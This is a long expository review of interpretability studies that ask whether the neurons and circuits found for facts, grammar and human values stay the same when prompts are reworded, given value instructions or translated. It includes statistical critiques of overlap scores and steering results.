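A set of neurons is degenerate if suppressing any part of it lowers the probability of the right answer by no more than a small threshold, while suppressing all of it lowers the probability by more than a large one. Checking every subset of n neurons would take about 2ⁿ tests, so Chen and colleagues checked only pairs. They found degenerate pairs in two multilingual models and also in BERT and GPT-2, so the duplication doesn't depend on a model storing each fact once per language. This evidence is weaker if the large threshold is less than twice the small one, because two neurons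 that each make a small, separate contribution could then also qualify.

If a model handled wealth this way, a search with one portrait might return the first group and a search with another portrait the second, giving a Jaccard overlap of zero. A transfer test by suppression could also fail, because the second group would compensate for the first. Amplifying the first group might still work, as copying values did in BERT. The most informative experiment would suppress each group alone and then both together, under both wordings.

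Transfer is not guaranteed, though. Chen and colleagues also edited neurons found in one language and measured the effect on the same facts in another. Their success score compares the change in the target fact with the change in an unrelated one, and an edit that changed both equally would score 2. These edits scored between 2.1 and 2.4, so they affected the target fact only slightly more than the unrelated one.

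### Searches with more than one right answer

Even a search without noise may have more than one right answer. The best evidence concerns circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that account for one behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by removing everything else and checking whether the remainder still gave the right answers.

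One study found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, and an average of 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

These counts don't carry over directly to language models, which are vastly larger and perform many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. But two circuits count as different even if they share most of their parts, so a large count doesn't by itself imply that the circuits overlap little.

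High overlap also doesn't prove that only one set of neurons works, because a search with a fixed scoring rule may settle on the same set every time and ignore others that work equally well. This may not matter to someone who only wants to edit a model. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. That view is less reassuring for an auditor who relies on one set of neurons to reveal a value.

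### How much circuits vary between samples

In language models, researchers can't list all valid circuits, but they can repeat a search and see how much the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for three small language models and three simple tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They measured how much the circuits' connections overlapped. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the prompts 100 times and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead.

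The 0.56 from repeating the search with the same wording is not a proper ceiling for the 0.80 from paraphrasing, so the two averages don't show that paraphrasing changed the circuits less. They cover different tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb task. For the repeated searches, they also resampled prompts with replacement, so each sample repeats some prompts and leaves out more than a third of them.

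Much of the variation comes from the prompts. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation from prompt to prompt was often about half of its mean. With the fast approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but a search that used only the PVQ's two items for power would have very few prompts to average over.

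The search settings mattered too. In one task, one variant of the method found a nine-connection circuit that shared a single connection with the six-connection circuit typical of the other variants, an overlap of 0.07. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. By the formula in Illustration 2, an overlap of 0.8 requires a detection rate of about 89 per cent. They also caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, because some of it may be noise that a better method would remove.

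*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces such a method. Like the older method, it changes the input gradually from one prompt to a contrasting one and adds up each connection's effect on the answer. It uses the actual change in a connection's activation at each step, whereas the older method assumes that the activation changes at a constant rate. With the new method, circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts with the same sentence template overlapped at least as much as with the older one.

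The differences between templates remained even with better scoring. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that tested verb agreement in various templates and searched GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, for a circuit for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, the researchers used a circuit that promoted plural verbs for one sentence to edit the model on another sentence, and the edit promoted singular verbs instead.

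They also tested whether models with far fewer non-zero weights would use one circuit for all templates. On a coding task, the overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but the overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount. The circuits had become more alike in general, so the rise wasn't good evidence of a shared circuit for the task. Research on value neurons needs the same control. If searches for wealth neurons under two wordings overlap by 0.3, but so do searches for wealth neurons and tradition neurons, the shared neurons probably have little to do with wealth in particular.

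The near-zero overlap between groups of templates doesn't necessarily contradict the figure of 0.80 for paraphrases, because Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts, without averaging, and their templates differ by more than phrasing. The verb that follows "The boy from the cities" has to agree with the first noun, while the verb that follows "The cities that the boy" has to agree with the second. The model has to find the subject in a different place, so it may well need different connections. The European Social Survey's new portrait raises a similar difficulty, because it differs from the original in content as well as phrasing.

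## Repeating the search with reworded factual questions

The closest experiments to the missing test on value neurons used facts instead. Researchers located the neurons behind a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", reworded the sentence and searched again. The main experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that are now old, so they are better evidence about the search method than about current systems.

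### A filter that assumes stability

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the search that most of this work uses. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron by its contribution to the right answer. The method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value aₖ in 20 steps and adds up the effect of each step on P, the probability of the right answer. With very small steps and all other neurons held fixed, the total is

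score = P(aₖ) − P(0).

This score is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if the neuron were switched off. ValueLocate instead counts how often a neuron is active.

A neuron passes if its score is more than a fifth of the highest score for that sentence. Dai and colleagues suspected that many passing neurons respond to grammar or vocabulary instead of the fact. To remove them, they used ParaRel, which has an average of 8.6 expert-written templates for each relation, all expressing it in different words. They assumed that all wordings of a fact share the neurons that express it but not the false positives, so they kept only the neurons that passed in most wordings. They first required 70 per cent of wordings, then adjusted the threshold in steps of 5 points until the average number of neurons per fact was between 2 and 5.

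The filter relies on the stability that a rewording test is meant to check. If a model used different neurons for each wording of a fact, the filter would discard them all as false positives. If few neurons recur in 70 per cent of the wordings, the requirement is lowered until more qualify. The final average of 4.1 neurons per fact is therefore not evidence that facts have stable neurons.

Switching the selected neurons off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. The neurons were also much more active on web sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, than on sentences that mentioned only the first (average activation 0.49 against 0.02). The search had not used those sentences, so some of the neurons' behaviour carries over to new wording.

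For comparison, Dai and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation alone and then applied the same filter. This found about as many neurons per fact as their main method, but switching them off lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.5 per cent. Facts with different relations shared nearly half of these neurons, but almost none of those found with the main method. So a neuron can recur in nearly every rewording and have almost nothing to do with the answer. ValueLocate may have the same problem because it also relies on activation, although its contrast between opposite poles should remove neurons that are active for everything.

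### One search for each wording

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), the group that described degenerate neurons, dropped the filter in *Knowledge Localization*. They ran a separate search for each wording of 27,610 facts from ParaRel. They tested GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b with three localisation methods. All three are variants of the method that adds up effects in small steps, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

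For each fact they calculated a consistency score:

C = (neurons found with more than one wording) / (neurons found with at least one wording)

With two wordings, C is the Jaccard overlap. With more than two, it is more lenient than counting only the neurons found in every search. Chen and colleagues chose C to reduce the influence of search errors, and they called a fact consistent if its score was above 0.1.

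They then set the weights of the neurons found with one wording to zero, to test whether this also affected the model's answers to other wordings. The table gives the share of rewordings that the model no longer answered correctly afterwards. The last column is for a second edit, which erased the neurons found with any wording of an inconsistent fact. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

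| Model | Facts inconsistent under all three methods | Rewordings erased, consistent facts | Rewordings erased, inconsistent facts | Rise in perplexity after erasing all wordings' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.47 | 0.09 | 202% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 55% | 0.34 | 0.11 | 150% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 77% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 105% |

The 0.04 for LLaMA3-8b is low because the edit's effect rarely carried over to the rewordings. The edit removed the answer to the question used in the search in 34 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 28 per cent for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons from all the wordings raised the 0.04 to 0.40, but it also changed the model's answers to half of the unrelated questions. Part of that damage may be due to the number of neurons erased rather than which ones, and no comparison with an equally large random set tested this.

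Chen and colleagues conclude that, for inconsistent facts, the neurons depend on the wording of the query rather than on the fact. They call this query localisation and propose that attention selects the neurons for each wording. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for a question, the activations of that question's neurons fell sharply, but the activations of neurons for its other wordings hardly changed.

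### What the low scores can show

The consistency score depends on how many wordings it pools. Suppose every search for a fact returns five neurons, two that recur in all wordings and three that appear in only one. With two wordings, the searches find eight different neurons and the score is 2/8, or 0.25. With nine wordings, they find 29 and the score is 0.07. Under the cut-off of 0.1, the same fact would count as consistent with two wordings and inconsistent with nine. ParaRel has different numbers of templates for different relations, so the cut-off isn't equally strict for all facts.

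Still, missed neurons alone can't explain such low scores. If each search found only a random half of a fixed set of neurons, the score would rise from 0.33 with two wordings to 0.98 with nine. The inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b average 0.03, so most of their neurons must turn up only once. Those neurons could be ones the model uses only for a particular wording, or they could be noise.

Even the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3-8b have an average score of only 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the method and cut-off. The paper reports a very large difference between consistent and inconsistent facts in a statistical test, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers had divided the facts by the same score they then compared. The test doesn't show that there are two kinds of fact, since the scores could just as well vary smoothly.

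The paper doesn't give a same-wording ceiling, the score for two searches with the same wording, which is needed to separate the effect of rewording from noise. This ceiling is harder to measure here than for values because the search uses a single sentence, and repeating it returns exactly the same neurons. A value search uses many prompts, which a researcher can split in half and compare. For the factual questions, a researcher could instead put an irrelevant sentence in front of the question and search again. If that also produced scores near 0.05, the low scores for rewordings would be weak evidence that rewording changes the neurons.

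The paper doesn't report a chance level either, though this is a smaller problem. If nine searches each picked 20 neurons at random from LLaMA3-8b's 458,752, the expected score would be about 0.0002, far below the average of 0.03.

Two further results suggest that wordings share a small core of neurons even where scores are low. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, counted the neurons that recurred in at least 70 per cent of the wordings. In the median relation, there were about 4.5 per fact in BERT and 1.7 in LLaMA2-7b. These counts are small, but random lists would almost never produce even one such neuron.

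The other result comes from Chen and colleagues themselves. They gave each neuron a new score that rewards a high average across a fact's wordings and penalises variation between them:

new score = 0.7 × average − 0.3 × standard deviation.

Erasing the highest-scoring neurons removed the answers to 30 per cent of rewordings of inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, up from 4 per cent, and raised perplexity by only 9 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the neurons are specific to the query, because if each wording had entirely separate neurons, a modest set should not affect them all. But the new score was calculated from the same wordings used for the test, so it is unknown whether erasing the selected neurons would also remove the answer to a wording left out of the search.

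On balance, the experiments show that a search with one sentence doesn't reliably identify the neurons behind another. They don't rule out shared neurons for the fact. It seems more likely that each search finds a few of these, along with many neurons that reflect the particular sentence or noise in the method.

### Names, and newer models

Stability may also depend on which part of the sentence changes. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for single neurons that identify a person or thing, then repeats the search with the same templates but a different form of the name. For Barack Obama, most misspellings and other variants led to the same early-layer neuron. Acronyms and names in other languages also led to the same neurons. For 131 of the 200 entities tested, suppressing such a neuron made the model lose facts specifically about that entity. But both this effect and the stability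 across spellings were much less consistent in other model families.

This is consistent with the low scores for facts. A model may recognise Obama the same way each time but use different neurons to recall his birthplace when the sentence changes. The equivalent for values would be a neuron that responds to any word for wealth, such as "rich" or "wealthy", but may not influence whether the model approves of wealth.

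*Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026), the most recent study, covers 16 models, 4,411 factual and mathematical targets and 76,766 controlled queries. It measures how stable internal states are, rather than how much lists of neurons overlap. Stability varied substantially even among questions a model had answered correctly. Within a model, higher stability generally went with higher accuracy when the researchers asked the questions in new ways. This means internal instability is not just an artifact of the search method, at least for questions with right answers.

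### Neurons that turn up for every fact

A high overlap can also mislead. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the 2021 search to the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons were each among the 20 highest-scoring for 16 to 19 of the prompts, whether the answer was Paris, Jupiter or the chemical symbol for gold.

Those eight neurons alone would give the lists for two unrelated facts an average Jaccard overlap of at least 0.14. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of only 0.1 to call a fact consistent. They searched all layers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a score in that range could come from neurons unrelated to the fact.

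Balogh argues that these neurons route information rather than store facts. They help determine how the layer adjusts a prediction that is already largely formed, and many of them push the prediction towards common words such as "the". Switching off each prompt's 20 top-scoring neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts and fell noticeably for only one.

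That result is odd because, by the formula above, a neuron with a positive score supports the right answer, so switching it off alone should lower that answer's probability. Perhaps the neurons interact strongly when 20 are switched off at once, or perhaps the lists included neurons with large negative scores, which make the right answer less likely. The second explanation would make the result much less surprising, and the result would then be evidence against storage in those particular neurons only.

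The evidence is also narrow, because it covers one layer of one small model and the prompts were about different facts, not rewordings of the same one. In BERT, Dai and colleagues found nearly the opposite result: facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average after filtering. Balogh leaves open whether BERT works differently. Even so, the experiment is another reason to compare search results across unrelated questions as well as across rewordings.

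### Grammar looks like knowledge

Niu and colleagues found some of the recurring neurons when they used nearly the same method to look for neurons for grammar, such as the choice between "himself" and "herself", instead of facts. Their GPT-2 neurons for the masculine form include 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer, which are all among the eight that Balogh found for almost every fact. This overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it supports the view that these neurons have some general function.

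Other grammar neurons are more specific. Niu and colleagues searched BERT for the neurons responsible for "this", "that", "these" and "those", using 1,000 sentences for each determiner-noun pair. The search found one neuron in layer 9 (counting from zero) for every pair with "these" or "those" and for no pair with "this" or "that". So the method can find the same neuron repeatedly when the model has such a neuron and the search averages over many contexts.

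Switching this neuron off made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, as expected if it encodes grammatical number. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't a plural word (English allows "scattered rioting") but mostly appears before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", regularities in how words occur together, and that these do not amount to knowledge. They add that editing the neurons shifted the probabilities but changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong determiner in at most 5.2 per cent of cases.

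Their most telling example of rewording uses ROME, another editing method, which changes the weights of a feed-forward layer instead of switching off neurons. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model completed a sentence about treating a toothache by recommending a lawyer. When the sentence said "tooth pain" instead, the model still recommended a dentist. The edit affected the completion for the word "toothache" but did not carry over to another name for the same condition.

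A neuron found with "It is important to him to be rich" could have the same limitation. It might link the word "rich" to a high grade because the two often occur together in approving text, and have no effect when the portrait is about expensive possessions instead. It could still pass a transfer test with closely related wording.

### When the instruction changes but the task does not

The experiments so far compare neurons, whereas *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) looked at how rewording changes the running vector inside a model. Asked to count how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14.

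Venkatesh then tried four other phrasings of the instruction. He tracked the answer through the model by treating the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the final layer's output and noting which number scored highest. The feed-forward block in layer 26 was the last to write the wrong answer under the original phrasing.

| Phrasing | Favoured before layer 26 | Favoured after layer 26 | Final answer |
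|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The task is the same in all five rows, but the internal state and the answer differ. Before layer 26, the state favours 10 under both the original and the "how many" phrasing, but the block changes it to 14 only under the original. A search for the neurons behind the wrong answer would probably find some in this block with one phrasing and miss them with the other.

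Venkatesh also trained linear probes under the original phrasing and found that they could read the correct count at layer 26, the same layer where the wrong answer took over. He concludes that the model represents the count but fails to pass it on to the output. If so, different phrasings could involve different neurons even though the model represents the same information.

The probes give only limited support for this. They were trained on prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words, where a higher count always meant a longer text, so they may have detected length rather than the count. Venkatesh didn't repeat the probes for the other phrasings, and tested each phrasing with only one prompt. The study shows that rewording can change how a model arrives at an answer internally, but it doesn't establish whether the count itself stays the same.

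### Ratings have no right answer

All the searches for knowledge neurons need a target answer. For a factual question, this is the correct answer, so a researcher can look for the neurons that make "Dublin" more likely however the question is worded. The portrait of the man who wants to be rich has no correct answer, so the researcher would have to choose a target. The obvious choice is the grade the model gives, but that can change with the wording. If the model answers "very much like me" to the original and "like me" to the rewording, the two searches look for neurons behind different answers. They could return different lists even if the model treats wealth the same way both times.

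A better target might be the average rating, weighted by the probability of each grade:

average rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 6 × P(6)

A neuron's score would then be the change in this average when the neuron is switched off. The target stays the same even when the model's answer shifts between two neighbouring grades, as long as both wordings use the same response scale.

The right answers in ParaRel vary from fact to fact, but questionnaire items share a scale, so many of them can receive a 6. Neurons that only promote the token "6" would reappear for every rewording of the item about being rich, and also for items about tradition or helping others. The control search should therefore use an item that measures another value but receives the same grade.

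Facts also make it easier to tell a good rewording from a bad one. If the correct answer is Dublin and a model says Cork after a rewording, something went wrong. If its rating for wealth falls by half a grade after a rewording, the model might have been inconsistent or might have picked up a real difference in meaning between the two portraits. People's answers can help us judge which is more likely, but they can't establish how the model understood the sentence.

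In one respect, the fact studies probably make value neurons look less stable than they are. Their lowest scores come from searches that used a single sentence, whereas ValueLocate averages over thousands of prompts and NeVA builds each direction from 70 pairs of texts. Both methods are closer to the pooled search that Chen and colleagues used to find neurons that affect several wordings. The success of that search is a good reason to pool wordings, but they should be more varied than the texts in either value dataset, and the test should use a wording that was not used in the search.

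## Value neurons with and without a value instruction

The studies of factual knowledge repeat a search with new wording, but they don't involve values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* covers all ten of Schwartz's values and searches for each value's neurons twice, first using a model's answers to ordinary user questions and then using its answers to the same questions after an instruction to hold the value. The paper calls the first kind of value expression intrinsic and the second prompted.

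Adding a value instruction is a bigger change than rewording a question. A model normally answers "How can I increase my salary?" without playing a role. If a system prompt (instructions for how the model should behave) describes the model as valuing achievement, the model has to play that role while answering. Differences between the two searches therefore can't show what rewording alone would do. But neurons found in both searches would be good candidates for neurons that stay the same under rewording, because they also appear after a larger change.

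### Two directions for each value

The researchers took 26,334 English opening questions from real chatbot conversations, all relevant to Schwartz's values. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer by how far it supported or opposed a given value, and the researchers used the labels to form two sets of answers, those that express the value and those that don't. In a check on 300 items, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators 91.5 per cent of the time.

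The value direction is the difference between the average residual streams of the two sets:

d = mean(h where the answer expresses the value) − mean(h where it doesn't)

Here h is an average over all tokens of an answer. Answers without an instruction give the intrinsic direction, and answers with one give the prompted direction.

The researchers also tried a probe, which is the method NeVA uses to find its directions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe separated the two sets of answers almost perfectly, but steering with its intrinsic direction raised PVQ scores by only 1.72 points on the six-point scale, compared with 2.41 for the difference of averages. A direction that classifies text well therefore does not always influence the answer most, and a search for neurons would start from a different vector depending on the method.

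Comparing answers has a weakness, because they can differ in topic as well as in the value they express. In the paper's own example for achievement, the answer that expresses the value responds to the question about a higher salary, while the other responds to someone who wants to stop measuring their self-worth by their productivity. If questions about pay usually get ambitious answers, averaging over thousands of questions won't remove the difference in topic, and the intrinsic direction will partly represent talk about careers.

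With an instruction, the model can bring achievement into almost any topic, so whether an answer expresses the value depends more on whether the model followed the instruction than on the topic. This may help explain why the researchers found that part of the prompted component is a general tendency to follow instructions.

### How far the directions agree

The two directions for a value have a positive cosine in every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

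The researchers also removed from each direction the part that lies along the other. For the prompted direction p and the intrinsic direction i, what remains is

p − ((p · i) / (i · i)) i.

This would remove nothing if the two directions were perpendicular and everything if they were parallel. It shortened the prompted directions by 32 to 73 per cent. If these percentages measure lost length, the cosines are between about 0.73 and 0.96 and the angles between 43 and 16 degrees, so the directions agree strongly but not completely.

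Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the full intrinsic direction raised its scores on the English PVQ by an average of 1.86 points, and steering with the full prompted direction raised them by 2.44. After the removal, the intrinsic remainder raised scores by only 0.23, while the prompted remainder still raised them by 1.31. In any given layer, the removal shortens both directions by the same proportion, because that proportion depends only on the angle between them, so shortening alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

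The contrast disappeared when the model answered the same items in free text and GPT-4o scored the answers on a ten-point scale. Each remainder then had about half the effect of its full direction. The apparent difference between two ways of holding a value may partly be a difference in how readily the model selects a questionnaire option.

Some evidence suggests that the directions also affect behaviour outside questionnaires. The researchers used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tracks unethical behaviour. The prompted power direction increased power-seeking by 11 per cent and the intrinsic one by 7 per cent, while both benevolence directions reduced it by about 3 per cent.

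### Sorting neurons by angle

The next step uses the directions to identify neurons. Two directions that aren't parallel span a plane, and a standard decomposition gives that plane two perpendicular axes, a shared axis and a difference axis. If the directions are equally long, the shared axis runs halfway between them. The difference axis has an intrinsic end and a prompted end.

The researchers project each neuron's output weight vector onto this plane and keep the 15 per cent with the longest projections. They classify a neuron as shared if its projection is within 30 degrees of the shared axis, intrinsic-unique if it is within 30 degrees of the intrinsic end of the difference axis, and prompted-unique if it is within 30 degrees of the prompted end. The remaining neurons belong to no group.

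Like NeVA, this method ignores when a neuron is active, so a shared neuron might be active only when there is an instruction.

The word "unique" is also too strong. Suppose the two directions are equally long and 40 degrees apart, which is within the range implied above. The table shows how closely three neurons would align with each direction, counting only the part of each neuron's output that lies in the plane of the two directions. All three would count as prompted-unique.

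| Angle from the shared axis, towards the prompted end | Cosine with prompted direction | Cosine with intrinsic direction |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 120° | −0.17 | −0.77 |

The first neuron writes mostly in the prompted direction. The third writes slightly against it and mainly opposes the intrinsic direction. A neuron that wrote exactly in the prompted direction would be only 20 degrees from the shared axis, so it would count as shared. The groups divide the plane reasonably, but they don't separate neurons for prompted expression from neurons for intrinsic expression.

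### How many neurons would chance put in each group?

Each group covers 60 of the plane's 360 degrees. If neurons wrote in random directions, each group would contain about a sixth of the neurons that pass the length filter, and half would fall into no group. The filter wouldn't prevent this, because it keeps the top 15 per cent whether or not the plane is related to values.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the search covers 15 layers of 18,944 neurons each, or 284,160 in all. The filter would keep about 42,600 of them, and about 7,100 would fall into each group by chance alone. Finding shared, intrinsic-unique and prompted-unique neurons therefore proves very little unless the groups are larger than chance predicts or edits show that the neurons have an effect.

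*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* provides part of the evidence needed on group size. The researchers varied the filter from the top 1 per cent to the top 30 per cent and the angle limit from 15 to 45 degrees. Shared neurons outnumbered either unique group at every setting, whereas random directions would make the three groups about equal.

The appendix gives 5,663 shared neurons under the strictest filter and 36,929 under the broadest, but these totals are hard to use. One per cent of the neurons in the 15 layers is only about 2,800, so 5,663 is too many for a single value if the filter works as described. That total may combine several values, but without knowing how, readers can't work out how many shared neurons to expect by chance.

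A surplus of shared neurons also doesn't have to come from the value. Trained neurons don't write in random directions, and many might tend to write along the shared axis because the model uses that part of the residual stream for some common purpose. As with overlaps between wordings, a good control would be a mismatched pair, such as the intrinsic direction for achievement and the prompted direction for tradition.

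### What happens when the neurons are amplified

The researchers also ran causal tests, in which they multiplied the activations of one group of neurons and left all others alone. The table shows the resulting change in English PVQ scores, averaged over the ten values.

| Model | Multiplier | Shared neurons | Intrinsic-unique neurons | Prompted-unique neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | +1.28 | +0.03 | +0.66 |
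| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | +1.07 | +0.43 | +0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | +0.34 | +0.35 | +0.39 |

In the two larger models, shared neurons had the largest effect of the three groups and also raised scores on translated questionnaires. In the smallest model, the three groups had almost the same effect.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the shared neurons matter, but two more comparisons would make it stronger. The first is with an edit to random neurons, which Su and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both included. The scores here show only the change from the unedited model. The second would amplify the same number of neurons from each group. The shared group is the largest, so amplifying all of it changes more neurons than amplifying either of the others.

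The edit may also understate what some neurons can do. Activations in these models can be negative, and a neuron with a negative activation pushes away from its output vector. Multiplying the activation by 7 makes that push seven times as strong. Unlike NeVA's edit, this one does not account for negative activations.

### The circle of values

If the shared axes capture the meaning of the values, they should be arranged like the values in Schwartz's circle. The researchers reduced the ten shared axes to two dimensions, then rotated and scaled the result to fit the circle as closely as possible. A fit of 1 would be perfect. They ran the same test with random directions and with the value labels shuffled.

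| Model | Four groups: shared axes | Four groups: random directions | Ten values: shared axes | Ten values: random directions | Ten values: shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The fit for the four higher-order groups is less impressive given that random directions reach more than 0.5. With only four points, rotation and scaling can make almost any arrangement fit roughly. The shared axes fit better than random directions in every model, but the confidence intervals overlap.

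For the ten separate values, only Qwen2.5-7B clearly beats random directions, though all three models beat the shuffled labels, the comparison the paper emphasises. The difference axes show no circular arrangement. The shared axes seem to recover some of the structure of human values in one model, but little in the other two.

### What the neurons respond to

So far the method has used only output weights. To find out what activates the neurons, the researchers ran 50,000 short extracts from web pages through each model and collected the ten that activated each neuron most. GPT-4o-mini then described what those ten had in common.

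In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found that prompted-unique neurons tend to respond to definitions and keywords that an instruction would contain. For example, a security neuron responds to words such as "warning" and "threat", and a stimulation neuron responds to "adventure" and "thrill". Intrinsic-unique neurons tend to respond to situations in which a value often comes up, even when nobody names it. For example, an achievement neuron responds to personal projects and to people overcoming setbacks.

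If this pattern is right, neurons tied to particular keywords should be the first to drop out when a questionnaire uses other words, whereas neurons that respond to a situation might stay. But the web extracts didn't include the instructions, so they show only that the neurons respond to related vocabulary. That the same neurons react to the instruction itself is an inference.

The examples are also a small and favourable selection. The researchers could identify a value-related meaning for only 8.7 per cent of the selected neurons under the strictest filter and 5 per cent under the broadest. More than nine in ten had no recognisable link to any value, though the researchers regard the proportion with one as stable enough to support their interpretation. The three intrinsic-unique neurons listed for achievement in the appendix respond to biomedical terms, to names and jargon, and to the formatting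 of Wikipedia pages. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the shared neurons listed for achievement responds to Scorpion, a character in the video game *Mortal Kombat*.

Some of these descriptions may be poor, because ten extracts are a narrow basis for describing a neuron. A neuron can also have a useful effect on an answer even if its strongest activations occur elsewhere. Still, the lists give little reason to treat a neuron's group as evidence of its meaning.

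Specificity is again a problem, because the three shared neurons listed for conformity in Qwen2.5-7B are also the three listed for power. One responds to the language of safety, approval and caution, another to intervals such as "daily" and "monthly", and the third to criticism and displeasure. Approval and criticism plausibly matter to both values, but "monthly" has no obvious connection with either. Finding these three again in a reworded search for power would therefore be weak evidence about power in particular.

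### Five hundred instructions and one average

The study varies the wording of the instruction widely, but its method averages over the differences. The researchers used five templates for the instruction. One sets up a role-play and gives the value a score of 6 out of 6, another presents a personal profile, and a third shows a multiple-choice question to which the model has supposedly answered "Strongly agree". They combined the templates with 100 definitions of each value, written by GPT-4o-mini, to make 500 versions per value, and randomly assigned one version to each question.

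Suppose the direction from a single version is the sum of three parts:

direction = c + t + r

Here c is common to all 500 versions, t comes from the template and r from the wording of the definition. If the template effects are independent and vary around zero, averaging over five templates shrinks t to about 1/√5, or 45 per cent, of its usual size. Averaging over 100 definitions shrinks r to about a tenth. Averaging doesn't reduce c, which includes the effect of anything that every version contains, such as the name of the value.

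Averaging the directions from the 500 versions is a sensible way to get a direction that doesn't depend on one phrase. But the average can't measure the effect of wording, because it would be the same whether the individual directions were nearly identical or widely scattered.

Each template accompanied about 5,270 questions, enough to calculate a separate direction and list of neurons for each one. The researchers could then properly test whether the neurons stay the same across templates by comparing the overlap between templates with the same-wording ceiling.

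One comparison in the appendices covers different kinds of instruction, but it measures the model's language, not its neurons. The researchers suspected that prompted directions make answers repetitive because the instructions supply the value's keywords, so they rewrote PVQ items as instructions that never name the value. The one for achievement begins "You tend to seek out difficult tasks". They then compared steering with the old prompted directions, the new ones and the intrinsic ones.

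The paper describes the resulting gain in variety as slight, but in its results the new instructions closed between half and all of the gap to intrinsic steering, depending on the measure. For example, a length-adjusted measure of distinct word pairs rose from 0.32 to 0.40, compared with 0.42 for intrinsic steering. But the range of words that the direction itself promotes hardly changed. Its score for how widely it spreads probability over the vocabulary rose from 0.141 to 0.159, while intrinsic directions scored 0.313.

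So rewording an instruction can noticeably change how a steered model writes, even when the range of words the direction promotes stays almost as narrow as before. The cosine between the old and new prompted directions is still missing, as is the overlap between the neurons each would select. Both directions already exist for Qwen2.5-7B, so comparing them would require no new answers from the model.

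## Translating the question

Translation changes an item far more than rewording it within one language does. If value neurons respond to the value rather than to particular words, they should still affect the model's answer when "It is important to him to be rich" is translated into Korean.

### English directions on translated questionnaires

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* includes such a test. The researchers added the directions they had extracted from English answers to the residual stream and gave the models the PVQ in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. The models chose one of the six verbal grades or, in a second version, answered in free text that GPT-4o scored out of ten. The table shows how much steering raised the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over the ten values.

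| Format and direction | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six grades, intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 | +1.74 |
| Six grades, prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 | +2.21 |
| Free text, intrinsic | +1.03 | +0.85 | +1.01 | +1.06 | +0.93 | +0.98 |
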